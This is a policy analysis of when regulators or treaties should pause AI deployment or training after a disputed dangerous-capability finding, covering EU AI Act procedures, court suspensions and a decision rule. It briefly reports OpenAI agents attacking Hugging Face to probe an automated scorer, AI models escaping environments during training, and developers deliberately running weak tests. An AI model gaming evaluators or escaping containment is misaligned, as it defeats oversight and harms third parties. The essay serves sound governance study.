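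The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "where necessary and appropriate". Oddly, only the milder request, to reduce the risk, has an explicit standard of evidence. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

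Under Article 93, the Commission requests these measures, but it can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter.

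Article 94 of the Act gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety. The authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the provider as soon as possible after acting and promptly review the measure.

A provider that faces a fine gets stronger rights. It has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the file, though only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted documents. But it has no right to see the file until the Commission issues those findings. The Commission can restrict a model before then, and Article 93 sets no limit on how long the restriction may last.

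### Does the Commission have a true interim power?

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able, at least on paper, to order interim measures against general-purpose AI models before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This power comes from Article 5(3) of the procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Act itself does not mention interim measures against these models.

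The Commission must show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the provider appears to have broken the Act on the evidence so far. A threshold finding would not be enough by itself. If evaluators concluded that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the Commission would still have to find that the provider had apparently failed in a duty, such as its duty to reduce that risk. The dispute would then be partly about the safeguards, as it was with Fable 5.

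Article 5(3) is a single sentence that sets no maximum duration or review date and does not require the Commission to open proceedings afterwards. By contrast, the EU's competition rules and its Digital Services Act limit interim orders to a specified period, which the Commission can renew. The right to a late hearing under Article 94 should apply, but a provider would have to answer the stated grounds without seeing the file.

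The rule also does not mention training. Keeping a model off the market is only an example of what the Commission may order, so the rule does not clearly exclude a training halt. But a halt would be hard to justify for a model that the provider was training outside the EU and had not yet offered inside it.

A provider could challenge the Commission's power to impose interim measures on AI models. The EU's legislators wrote interim measures into the Digital Services Act, but for AI models the Commission put them in its own procedural rules. The legislators had authorised it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, which does not clearly allow it to create a power to block a model. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw models, and that the new rule only lets it act sooner. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals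 how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* supports that view by describing the draft, which already contained the interim power, as creating no new substantive obligations.

Enforcing an interim order may be difficult too. Article 101 of the Act lists the conduct for which the Commission can fine a model provider, and disobeying an interim order isn't on the list. The Commission would have to punish the underlying infringement or make a separate request under Article 93.

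A competition case gives some idea of how fast the Commission might act. In 2026 it ordered interim measures against Meta over rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp. The Commission says such measures required an apparent infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable harm; Article 5(3) requires only serious damage. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2025, sent objections in February and April, and issued the order on 9 June. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* describes this as rapid. The AI rules would allow a much faster order, but the Commission would still have to write a decision that could withstand a court challenge.

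### What the Commission has done so far

As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not ordered interim measures against a model or asked a provider to withdraw one. It began with requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first to 24 August 2026 and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.

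Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. In October Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety from more than 30 companies, so one of the two accounts probably mixes up the sets. Neither set of requests is a finding that a company broke the law.

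On 11 September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also reminded developers of the Commission's stronger powers, saying that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

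### National measures against AI systems

Article 79 contains a more complete procedure, but it covers AI systems rather than models. When a national authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it gives the company at most 15 working days to correct the problem or withdraw the system. If the company does neither, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include banning the system from the national market.

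The authority then notifies the Commission and the other EU countries and passes on the company's arguments. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act prohibits outright. If nobody objects, the law treats the measure as justified. If somebody does, the Commission consults the company and must decide within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. The national ban can stay in force in the meantime.

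Unlike Article 5(3), this procedure requires a second authority to rule by a fixed date if there is an objection. But the company can't trigger that review itself. It has to persuade another country or the Commission to object, or go to a national court.

The procedure would also not cover many of the best-known products. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which a national authority would most naturally enforce in this way, don't apply until December 2027.

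### Asking the EU courts to suspend a decision

A provider normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, which the provider must also apply for. The court's president usually decides that application alone. In a very urgent case, the president can briefly suspend the decision before hearing the Commission.

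The provider must meet three conditions similar to those CAS uses: a case with some apparent merit, an urgent need to avoid serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and an interest that outweighs the public interest in applying the decision immediately.

Urgency is usually the hardest condition for a company to meet. The court generally regards lost revenue as reparable because the company can claim compensation later. The exceptions are losses that threaten the company's survival or would permanently damage its market position. A start-up whose only model was offline might meet that test, but a company with several other products probably wouldn't.

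An Article 5(3) order is formally a decision, so a provider could clearly challenge it. It is less certain that a provider could challenge an Article 93 request, because only acts with binding legal effects can be challenged. The threat of a fine is a strong argument that the request has such effects.

Amazon's challenge under the Digital Services Act shows how the conditions work. In July 2023 the company asked the court to suspend a duty to publish details of the advertisements on its site. The court's president granted the suspension nearly three months later, in September. The Commission appealed, and in March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned the suspension. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law without delay. A developer would find it even harder to outweigh the public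 interest if the alleged risk were a biological attack.

### The Italian order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, provisionally banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The urgent order took effect immediately, without a prior hearing. The Garante acted under the EU's privacy law, years before the AI Act applied, and later allowed OpenAI's product to return subject to conditions.

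The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. It also cited a leak of users' conversations and payment details on 20 March. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done in response, and faced a possible fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, since it couldn't run the service there without processing Italian users' data.

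The two sides met by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month for the ban to be suspended. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice, rely on a different legal basis for training, and let people object to its use of their data or ask for corrections. It also had to ask Italian users to confirm their age. It had until 15 May for an information campaign and until 30 September for a proper age-verification system.

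ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after the ban. The underlying case lasted until December 2024, when the Garante announced a €15 million fine. OpenAI said it would appeal.

The published list made this order easier to resolve than the US order of June 2026, which stated no conditions for its removal. OpenAI knew what it had to do to restore the service, and outsiders could check whether it had complied. Because the deadlines were separate, users didn't have to wait for the slowest repair. But the Garante wrote the list after the service had been offline for a week and a half, and OpenAI had to negotiate with the authority that had banned it.

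Most of the conditions concerned notices and settings that OpenAI could change within days. Conditions about a model's dangerous abilities would be much harder to write and meet.

### Draft AI treaties

An EU order can't bind a developer that stays out of the European market, so several researchers have drafted treaties to limit AI development worldwide. The most detailed is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival.

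The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If the inspectors disagreed about a planned run, it could not begin, so no interim order would be needed to stop it.

Article XI governs disputes between countries. A country that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this does not resolve the dispute, it goes to an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The Council can impose restrictions or call for sanctions only after finding a violation. It has no deadline for making that finding, and Article XI contains no interim measures.

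Other articles partly fill the gap:

- If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a technical body can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe.
- A country that discovers an illegal run on its territory must report and halt it. The run can resume only with the technical body's approval.
- If inspectors can't establish what a group of AI chips is doing, the operator must switch the chips off.
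- Once the Council approves an inspection of a suspected site, the host country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Officials can search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime.

The power to pause a run is the closest counterpart to stopping training over a disputed threshold finding. The draft sets no standard of evidence for a pause and doesn't provide for a hearing or a review date. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could cancel a pause on an American developer, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. The power would work best against developers in countries without a seat on the Council.

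The Council also makes its own decisions by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. The other country could then resort to "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. It would need credible evidence and should normally try sanctions first, but it would not need the Council's permission. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade countries to wait for a ruling, but the Council might be unable to reach one in a serious dispute between the United States and China.

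The draft contains one well-designed temporary power. If delay would endanger security, the head of the technical body can immediately change the compute limits or the definition of restricted research. The change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This power applies to general rules, not individual disputes, but a similar clause could let the technical body freeze a suspicious project for 30 days while inspectors visit.

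*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a moratorium on dangerous AI development and draws partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI draft also draws partly on the Convention, but shortens its ten-day deadline to five days. The Convention provides for explanations and surprise inspections, and its members can suspend a country's treaty rights if that country fails to correct a problem in time. But it has no procedure for halting a suspected activity while the dispute is open.

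Without such a procedure, countries may stop complying in response to an alleged breach. This happened with New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. In January 2023 the US government accused Russia of violating the treaty by refusing inspections. Russia made its own accusations and suspended its participation in February, and the United States later withheld some of its data in return. Each side therefore knew less about the other's weapons than before the dispute. An AI treaty that depends on inspections could fail in the same way.

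### Provisional measures in the law of the sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea avoids part of this problem by giving interim disputes to a court. Under Article 290, a court or tribunal that appears to have jurisdiction can order provisional measures, but only to preserve the parties' rights or prevent serious harm to the marine environment. A party must request the measures, and both parties must have a chance to be heard. The court can change or revoke the measures when circumstances change.

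Setting up an arbitration panel can take months, so the Convention also covers urgent requests made before the panel is in place. If the parties can't agree within two weeks on who should hear such a request, it goes to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

In 1999 Australia and New Zealand used this procedure to stop Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. The countries disagreed about whether the stock could withstand the extra catch. The Tribunal said it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but called for "prudence and caution". Four weeks after the request, it ordered all three countries to stay within their last agreed quotas and to count any experimental catch towards those quotas. A year later, the arbitration panel decided it had no jurisdiction and revoked the order.

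A later case between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire concerned offshore oil in waters that both claimed. In April 2015 a chamber of the Tribunal prohibited new drilling but allowed work on existing wells to continue, partly because abandoned equipment could deteriorate and pollute the sea. The final judgment in September 2017 largely favoured Ghana, which by then had been unable to drill new wells in the disputed area for more than two years.

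Article 290 requires countries to comply promptly, but the Tribunal cannot force them to. In November 2013 it ordered Russia to release the Greenpeace ship Arctic Sunrise and its crew in return for a bond of €3.6 million. Russia refused to take part in the case and kept the ship until June 2014.

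## Whether a disputed finding should stop deployment or training

An automatic pause would start as soon as an evaluator reported that a model had crossed a capability threshold, and would last until someone settled the dispute. As with a mandatory suspension in sport, nobody would weigh the individual case first. AI law contains few rules like this. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding duties to stop a system in only seven. None of them fully set out when the system could restart.

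California may go further. In November 2026 it published recommendations that include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that such an order would stay in force while courts heard the developer's appeal. The state would use this power only in exceptional cases, when the danger was grave and the developer could not or would not deal with it, so an official would still have to judge each case.

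The argument for an automatic pause has five premises:

1. The finding is reliable enough to act on.
2. Harm done during the dispute could not be undone.
3. The pause costs less than that harm.
4. The dispute will be settled quickly.
5. The pause stops the harm.

The premises can partly make up for one another. If the possible harm is enormous, for example, a less reliable finding may be enough.

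### The case for and against each premise

Evaluators' error rates are largely unknown, which counts against the first premise. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But Scher and colleagues, who favour strict limits on AI, also write that the field has no reliable way to predict when systems will develop dangerous capabilities.

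An interim measure doesn't require proof. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. China acted on 11 March, the European regulator on the 12th and the US regulator on the 13th. The cause turned out to be a design flaw that affected the whole fleet.

Still, the regulators were responding to two crashes, whereas a threshold finding may come before any accident. They also had evidence about that specific type of aircraft. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to all deepwater drilling, and a judge blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. A finding about one AI model is similarly weak evidence for pausing a developer's other models.

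The second premise is doubtful for many kinds of misuse. A bank can refund a fraud victim, and a software company can patch a flaw. A pause can itself do irreparable harm, much as a suspension can make an athlete miss an Olympic final. But the highest thresholds concern events such as a biological attack, and nobody can take back instructions a model has already given the attacker.

A threshold therefore has to be high enough that crossing it makes such harm likely. American courts have a similar requirement for preliminary injunctions, applying much the same three conditions as CAS plus a public interest test. Perez notes that the Supreme Court rejected a mere "possibility" of irreparable harm as too lenient. An automatic rule would not assess the likelihood of harm in each case, so whoever writes the threshold has to assess it in advance.

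Developers can put a dollar figure on the third premise. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It would lose at most that much revenue a day if one model went offline, since customers could switch to its other models. Most of its revenue depends on usage while many of its costs are fixed, so a pause would cut income much faster than spending. Anthropic's prospectus also lists reputational damage from government actions as a risk, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

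A pause can do harm that lasts after it ends. By the time the government's drilling ban ended, rigs had left the Gulf of Mexico and the number of permits had fallen sharply. Two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Customers who move to another AI model during a pause may not come back.

Even so, an 18-day pause at $184 million a day would cost about $3.3 billion, which a government could repay if the pause proved mistaken. A pandemic would cost far more, and nobody could repay it. The third premise is therefore plausible for biological weapons, but it is harder to establish for cybersecurity, because defenders also use the model to find flaws, and a pause leaves those flaws unfixed.

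The fourth premise looks weak if sport is a guide, since a contested doping case can take a year. The 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. But the law can limit how long an emergency order lasts without a court's approval, as the US Clean Air Act does by capping the environmental regulator's own emergency orders at 60 days.

The activity can also resume before the dispute is over. Airlines could fly the Boeing 787 again in 2013 once they had modified its batteries, even though the accident investigation was still open. If the disputed finding concerned a faulty safeguard, an AI developer could likewise fix it and resume during the dispute. If the finding concerned the model's underlying ability, there might be nothing to repair, and the fourth premise would depend on how fast someone could run a better test.

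The fifth premise fails if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, as Anthropic said they could in the dispute over Fable 5.

Some systems are also hard to stop. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible in principle, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop AI agents, and mostly lacked the legal authority to stop systems causing informational and economic harms. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figures are rough. California's proposals address the technical gap by requiring developers to prepare shutdown procedures and have outsiders test them.

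An abrupt stop can cause harm. In July 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes. The train later rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. Hospitals or power companies that depend on a model would similarly need a safe way to transfer its work before anyone switched it off.

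### A simple rule for pausing

We can combine the premises into a rule. Let p be the probability that the finding is right, C the daily loss from a needless pause, and H the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model in use, minus the daily loss from a justified pause.

There are two possible mistakes. Pausing a safe model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C a day, and failing to pause a dangerous one has an expected cost of p × H. Pausing is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

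**p > C / (C + H)**

Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm a day and a pause would do 10. Then C is 10, H is 90, and the cut-off is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. An authority should pause the model if the chance that the finding is right is above 10%, even if the finding is probably wrong, because a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless pause.

This assumes that the pause stops all the harm. If it stops only half, the net benefit of a justified pause falls from 90 to 40, and the cut-off rises to 20%. If it stops only a tenth, the net benefit falls to zero, so pausing isn't worthwhile even if the finding is certainly right.

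The length of the dispute doesn't appear in the rule, since it multiplies both sides equally. This is reasonable only while daily costs stay the same. Suppose customers wait for a week and then start to leave, so that a pause costs 2 units a day in the first week, 10 in the second and 50 after that. If the harm stays at 100 units a day, the cut-off is 2% in the first week, 10% in the second and 50% from the third. A finding with a 30% chance of being right would justify pausing for two weeks but not for a third. A pause should therefore have an early review date, by which the authority must produce better evidence or lift the pause.

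The rule also becomes unreliable when the harm is a single catastrophe, because the cut-off then depends on a small probability that nobody can estimate accurately. A disaster that would do a million units of harm, with a one in 10,000 chance of happening on any day, averages 100 units of harm a day and gives the same 10% cut-off. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the cut-off falls to 1%, and if it is one in 100,000, pausing is never worthwhile.

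If the possible loss is large enough, such as human extinction, an authority that followed the rule literally would have to pause a model on almost any accusation, even a rumour. For catastrophic risks, it makes more sense to apply the rule only to findings that meet a minimum standard of evidence, such as having been reproduced by a second team.

### What a second test adds

A positive test is often weaker evidence than it seems when dangerous models are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of the models tested are dangerous, and that the test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 safe.

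| Results | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One positive | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two positives | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| A positive, then a negative | 4.5 | 85.5 | 5% |

About two in three models that test positive once are safe, but the 32% chance that such a model is dangerous is still well above the 10% cut-off, so the rule would pause them all. If a second, independent test is also positive, the chance of danger rises to 81% and the pause continues. If it is negative, the chance falls back to 5% and the model can return. A quick second test is valuable because it would allow most of the safe models that the first test wrongly flagged to return.

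The 81% figure holds only if the two tests make errors independently. Suppose instead that half of the 95 false alarms come from a flaw that both tests share, such as a faulty scoring program. Those 47.5 models test positive again, along with about five of the others, and the chance that a model with two positives is dangerous drops to 44%. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 32%.

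A recent case gives reason to expect that separate evaluations will share flaws. According to the investigation by METR and Redwood Research that Perez cites, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. A model that understands the scorer may get a result that misrepresents its ability, and a second evaluator who uses the same scorer could be misled in the same way.

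Two evaluators may also use the same public questions. If another laboratory had repeated the public test on which Astra scored 100%, it would probably have got the same result and learned nothing about whether Astra had memorised the answers.

In the dispute over Fable 5, another team could have confirmed that the technique worked by using Amazon's prompts to obtain the same exploit. But that would not have shown whether the model gave attackers anything new, a question Anthropic addressed by comparing Fable 5 with weaker models.

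A useful second test needs a different team, different tasks, a separate scoring method and a comparison with models already in use. It also needs at least as much skill and computing time as the first. Otherwise a negative result may only show that the second team was worse at drawing out the model's abilities, and releasing the model on that basis would be a mistake.

### Deployment pauses and training halts

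The argument's conclusion depends on whether a pause would stop deployment or training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two sources of danger: having a model of a given ability in use, which adds risk each month, and training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, which adds risk with each gain in ability. A training halt removes the second danger but leaves the first, because the existing model is still running.

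| | Harm a pause could prevent | Main cost | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public deployment | Misuse by customers | Lost revenue and disrupted work | Easily |
| Internal use | Escapes, theft, and use in building a successor | Slower research | Only with inside access |
| Released weights | Very little after release | Disruption for users who comply | Hardly at all |
| Training run | The dangers of a more capable model, and escapes during training | Idle hardware and a smaller lead | With difficulty |

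#### Public deployment

The five premises fit a public deployment best. The developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, and customers can see that it has done so. The harm is also immediate if attackers already know how to misuse the model. But a needless pause also hurts the most people when the model is publicly deployed, so there is a strong case for reviewing any pause quickly.

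#### Internal use

Keeping a model inside the company means fewer people can misuse it, but doesn't make it safe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking an internal test with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents.

A pause on internal use is less disruptive than a public one because customers lose nothing. It can also be limited to one kind of use. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. After a threshold finding, a developer could extend such a wait until a second team had tested the model.

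An interim pause would be hard to enforce. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the software blog Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic exempts safety work from the 14 days and itself decides what counts as safety work. To check compliance, an outside authority would need to see how staff were using the model, since the company's product pages would look the same either way.

#### Released weights

The fifth premise largely fails once a developer has published a model's weights, because a pause doesn't stop other people from using their copies. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already on independent servers are hard to disable.

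The case for an automatic pause is strongest just before a developer publishes a model's weights, because publishing a dangerous model cannot be reversed. A month's delay does limited harm, and the developer can still publish if the finding proves wrong. Even a fairly weak finding should be enough to delay publication until someone has repeated the test.

#### A training run

A training halt is technically easy to reverse because developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run and can resume from the latest one. The hardware is harder to pause. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month under one set of contracts for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is roughly $100 million a day, whether or not the chips are in use. The loss from a halt should be smaller, because a developer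 can move some of the chips to other work, as OpenAI did in August.

A pause's effect on competition could matter more. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive called the delay "very substantial" and wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

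Gan's model suggests that a short halt would not usually let a distant rival take the lead. In his example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. Much of the follower's early progress comes from adopting the leader's ideas, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs 4.4 months. These results come from an invented scenario and are not forecasts, but they suggest that a clear leader would lose only part of its advantage in a six-week halt. Two American companies only a month apart could easily change places.

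The benefit of a training halt is less certain than that of a deployment pause, because a halt prevents harm from a model that doesn't exist yet. But halting training before a model becomes dangerous might avoid the need for more intrusive controls later. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe in use, governments must control use as well as training, and that controlling use requires more intrusive measures.

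A training halt is the wrong remedy when the dispute is about whether the current model can help a customer build a weapon, because the customer would still have access to the model. A halt makes sense if the finding suggests that further training would produce an ability that the developer's safeguards could not contain, or if the model is already trying to escape during training.

Much of the public debate is about a far longer halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first, and favours slowing down instead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because making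 very advanced AI safe will take many years.

Neither view settles whether one disputed run should stop for a few weeks. An interim halt only has to last long enough to answer a particular question. Amodei's six-week delay shows that a developer can oppose a general pause and still accept a short delay.

#### Checking a training halt

A rival has little reason to trust a halt it cannot verify. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date, and nobody will see the new start in January. The company mentioned a delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement could carry legal penalties. That is some evidence the delay was real, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic did other training instead.

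The problem is harder between countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that rivals who agree to slow or stop training need a way to confirm that both are doing so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" that would combine technical controls on chips, records of their locations, and legal powers over their owners. It acknowledges that the technology and the political will may not arrive in time.

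Gan adds that verification becomes more demanding the longer a pause lasts. Both sides keep acquiring chips, so a country that secretly restarts can advance faster than it could have at the start. In his example, the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to under six after two years. A voluntary agreement between the two countries remains worthwhile for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement isn't worthwhile at all.

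An interim halt of a few weeks would end long before that, but it would need inspectors ready on the first day, because setting up an inspection system could take longer than the halt. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has said that a coordinated pause would hold only if all the leading laboratories took part. A halt over one disputed run wouldn't require them all to stop, but a laboratory could justify complying much more easily if a rival promised to accept the same rule when its own model was under suspicion.

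### Would automatic pauses discourage testing?

An automatic pause gives developers a reason not to look for problems. In the earlier example, even a safe model has a 10% chance of failing each test. If every failure leads to a 30-day pause and the developer loses 10 units a day, the developer of a safe model loses an average of 30 units by running one optional test. Running two independent tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 19%, so the most conscientious developers, who run the most tests, would face the most pauses.

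A developer could also run the tests badly on purpose. A poorly run test gives a low score, so the developer can produce a reassuring result without falsifying anything. An automatic pause based only on the developer's own tests would reward this.

Compulsory outside testing removes much of a developer's incentive to stay ignorant of a model's problems, if the evaluator decides what to test. In sport, refusing a test is itself a violation. California's recommendations would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Anthropic has offered the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies.

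Developers would still find many problems first, so the rules should also give them a reason to report what they find. A developer that came forward would still face a pause, but the pause might be shorter at first, or the developer might be allowed to propose a narrower one. If an outsider found a danger that the developer had concealed, the pause could be longer and the developer could be fined.

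Accusations by competitors are the opposite danger. Amazon researchers wrote the report behind the June order. Amazon invests in Anthropic, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that major cloud companies also compete with it through their own models. There is no evidence that rivalry prompted the report, and Amazon would lose money if its investment fell in value. But a rule that stopped a model whenever a competitor made an accusation would encourage companies to accuse their rivals.

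Railways have long had to deal with people misusing a stop that anyone can trigger. British passengers can be fined for using an emergency alarm "without reasonable cause", yet Perez reports that one train company recorded 219 deliberate activations in a year. Penalties for false reports would probably deter AI companies better than drunken passengers, because companies are easier to identify and have more to lose. However, penalties would be unlikely to prevent reports that are exaggerated but technically true.

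A better protection is to let anyone report a problem but allow only an accredited evaluator to trigger a pause, and only after reproducing the problem. The evaluator should then try the same technique on competing models. If those models give the same dangerous help, the restriction should apply to them too. A company would then hesitate to report a minor flaw in a competitor's model if its own model shared it.

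Governments can also misuse the power, but an automatic rule gives officials less room than discretion would to punish a company they dislike, because they must apply the same published test to every developer. This protection disappears if those officials also control the evaluator, so the evaluator needs secure funding and leaders whom ministers can't dismiss over an unwelcome result.

### A full stop or graded limits

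In many disputes, a company can restrict a product instead of withdrawing it. When American regulators found fault with Tesla's driver-assistance software in 2023, the company recalled about two million cars by sending them an update that added warnings and restrictions, and owners could keep driving them. An AI developer can likewise disable one function, send risky requests to a weaker model, or limit access to customers it has vetted.

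The US government tried vetted access with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). The partial return of Mythos 5 that month worked similarly.

The earlier example can show when vetted access is better than a full stop. Suppose vetted access causes a loss of 2 units a day and prevents 80 of the 100 units of harm, while a full stop causes a loss of 10 units a day and prevents all of the harm. The table gives the total expected loss per day, again with invented numbers.

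| Chance that the finding is right | No limit | Vetted access | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 32% | 32 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 81% | 81 | 18.2 | 10 |

Vetted access is slightly better than a full stop after one positive test, but a full stop is much better after a second independent positive. If the second test is negative, vetted access is still worth keeping for a while, though a full stop would do more harm than it prevented. On these figures, vetted access is the best choice when the chance of danger is between 2.5% and 40%.

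The result depends on the restriction working. Vetting customers helps against anonymous attackers, but it won't contain a model that breaks out of its environment while doing honest work for an approved customer. If a single successful request could lead to a catastrophe, the assumption that the restriction prevents 80% of the harm may also be unrealistic, since an attacker needs only one route past the limits. A full stop would then be justified at a lower probability.

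Vetted access also affects companies unequally. Large companies are likely to get approval first because they have compliance staff and contacts in government. A start-up that poses no greater risk may have to wait while its bigger competitors use the model. An authority that chooses this option should publish its approval criteria and set a deadline for answering applications. Otherwise, a temporary safety measure could give the companies approved first a lasting advantage.
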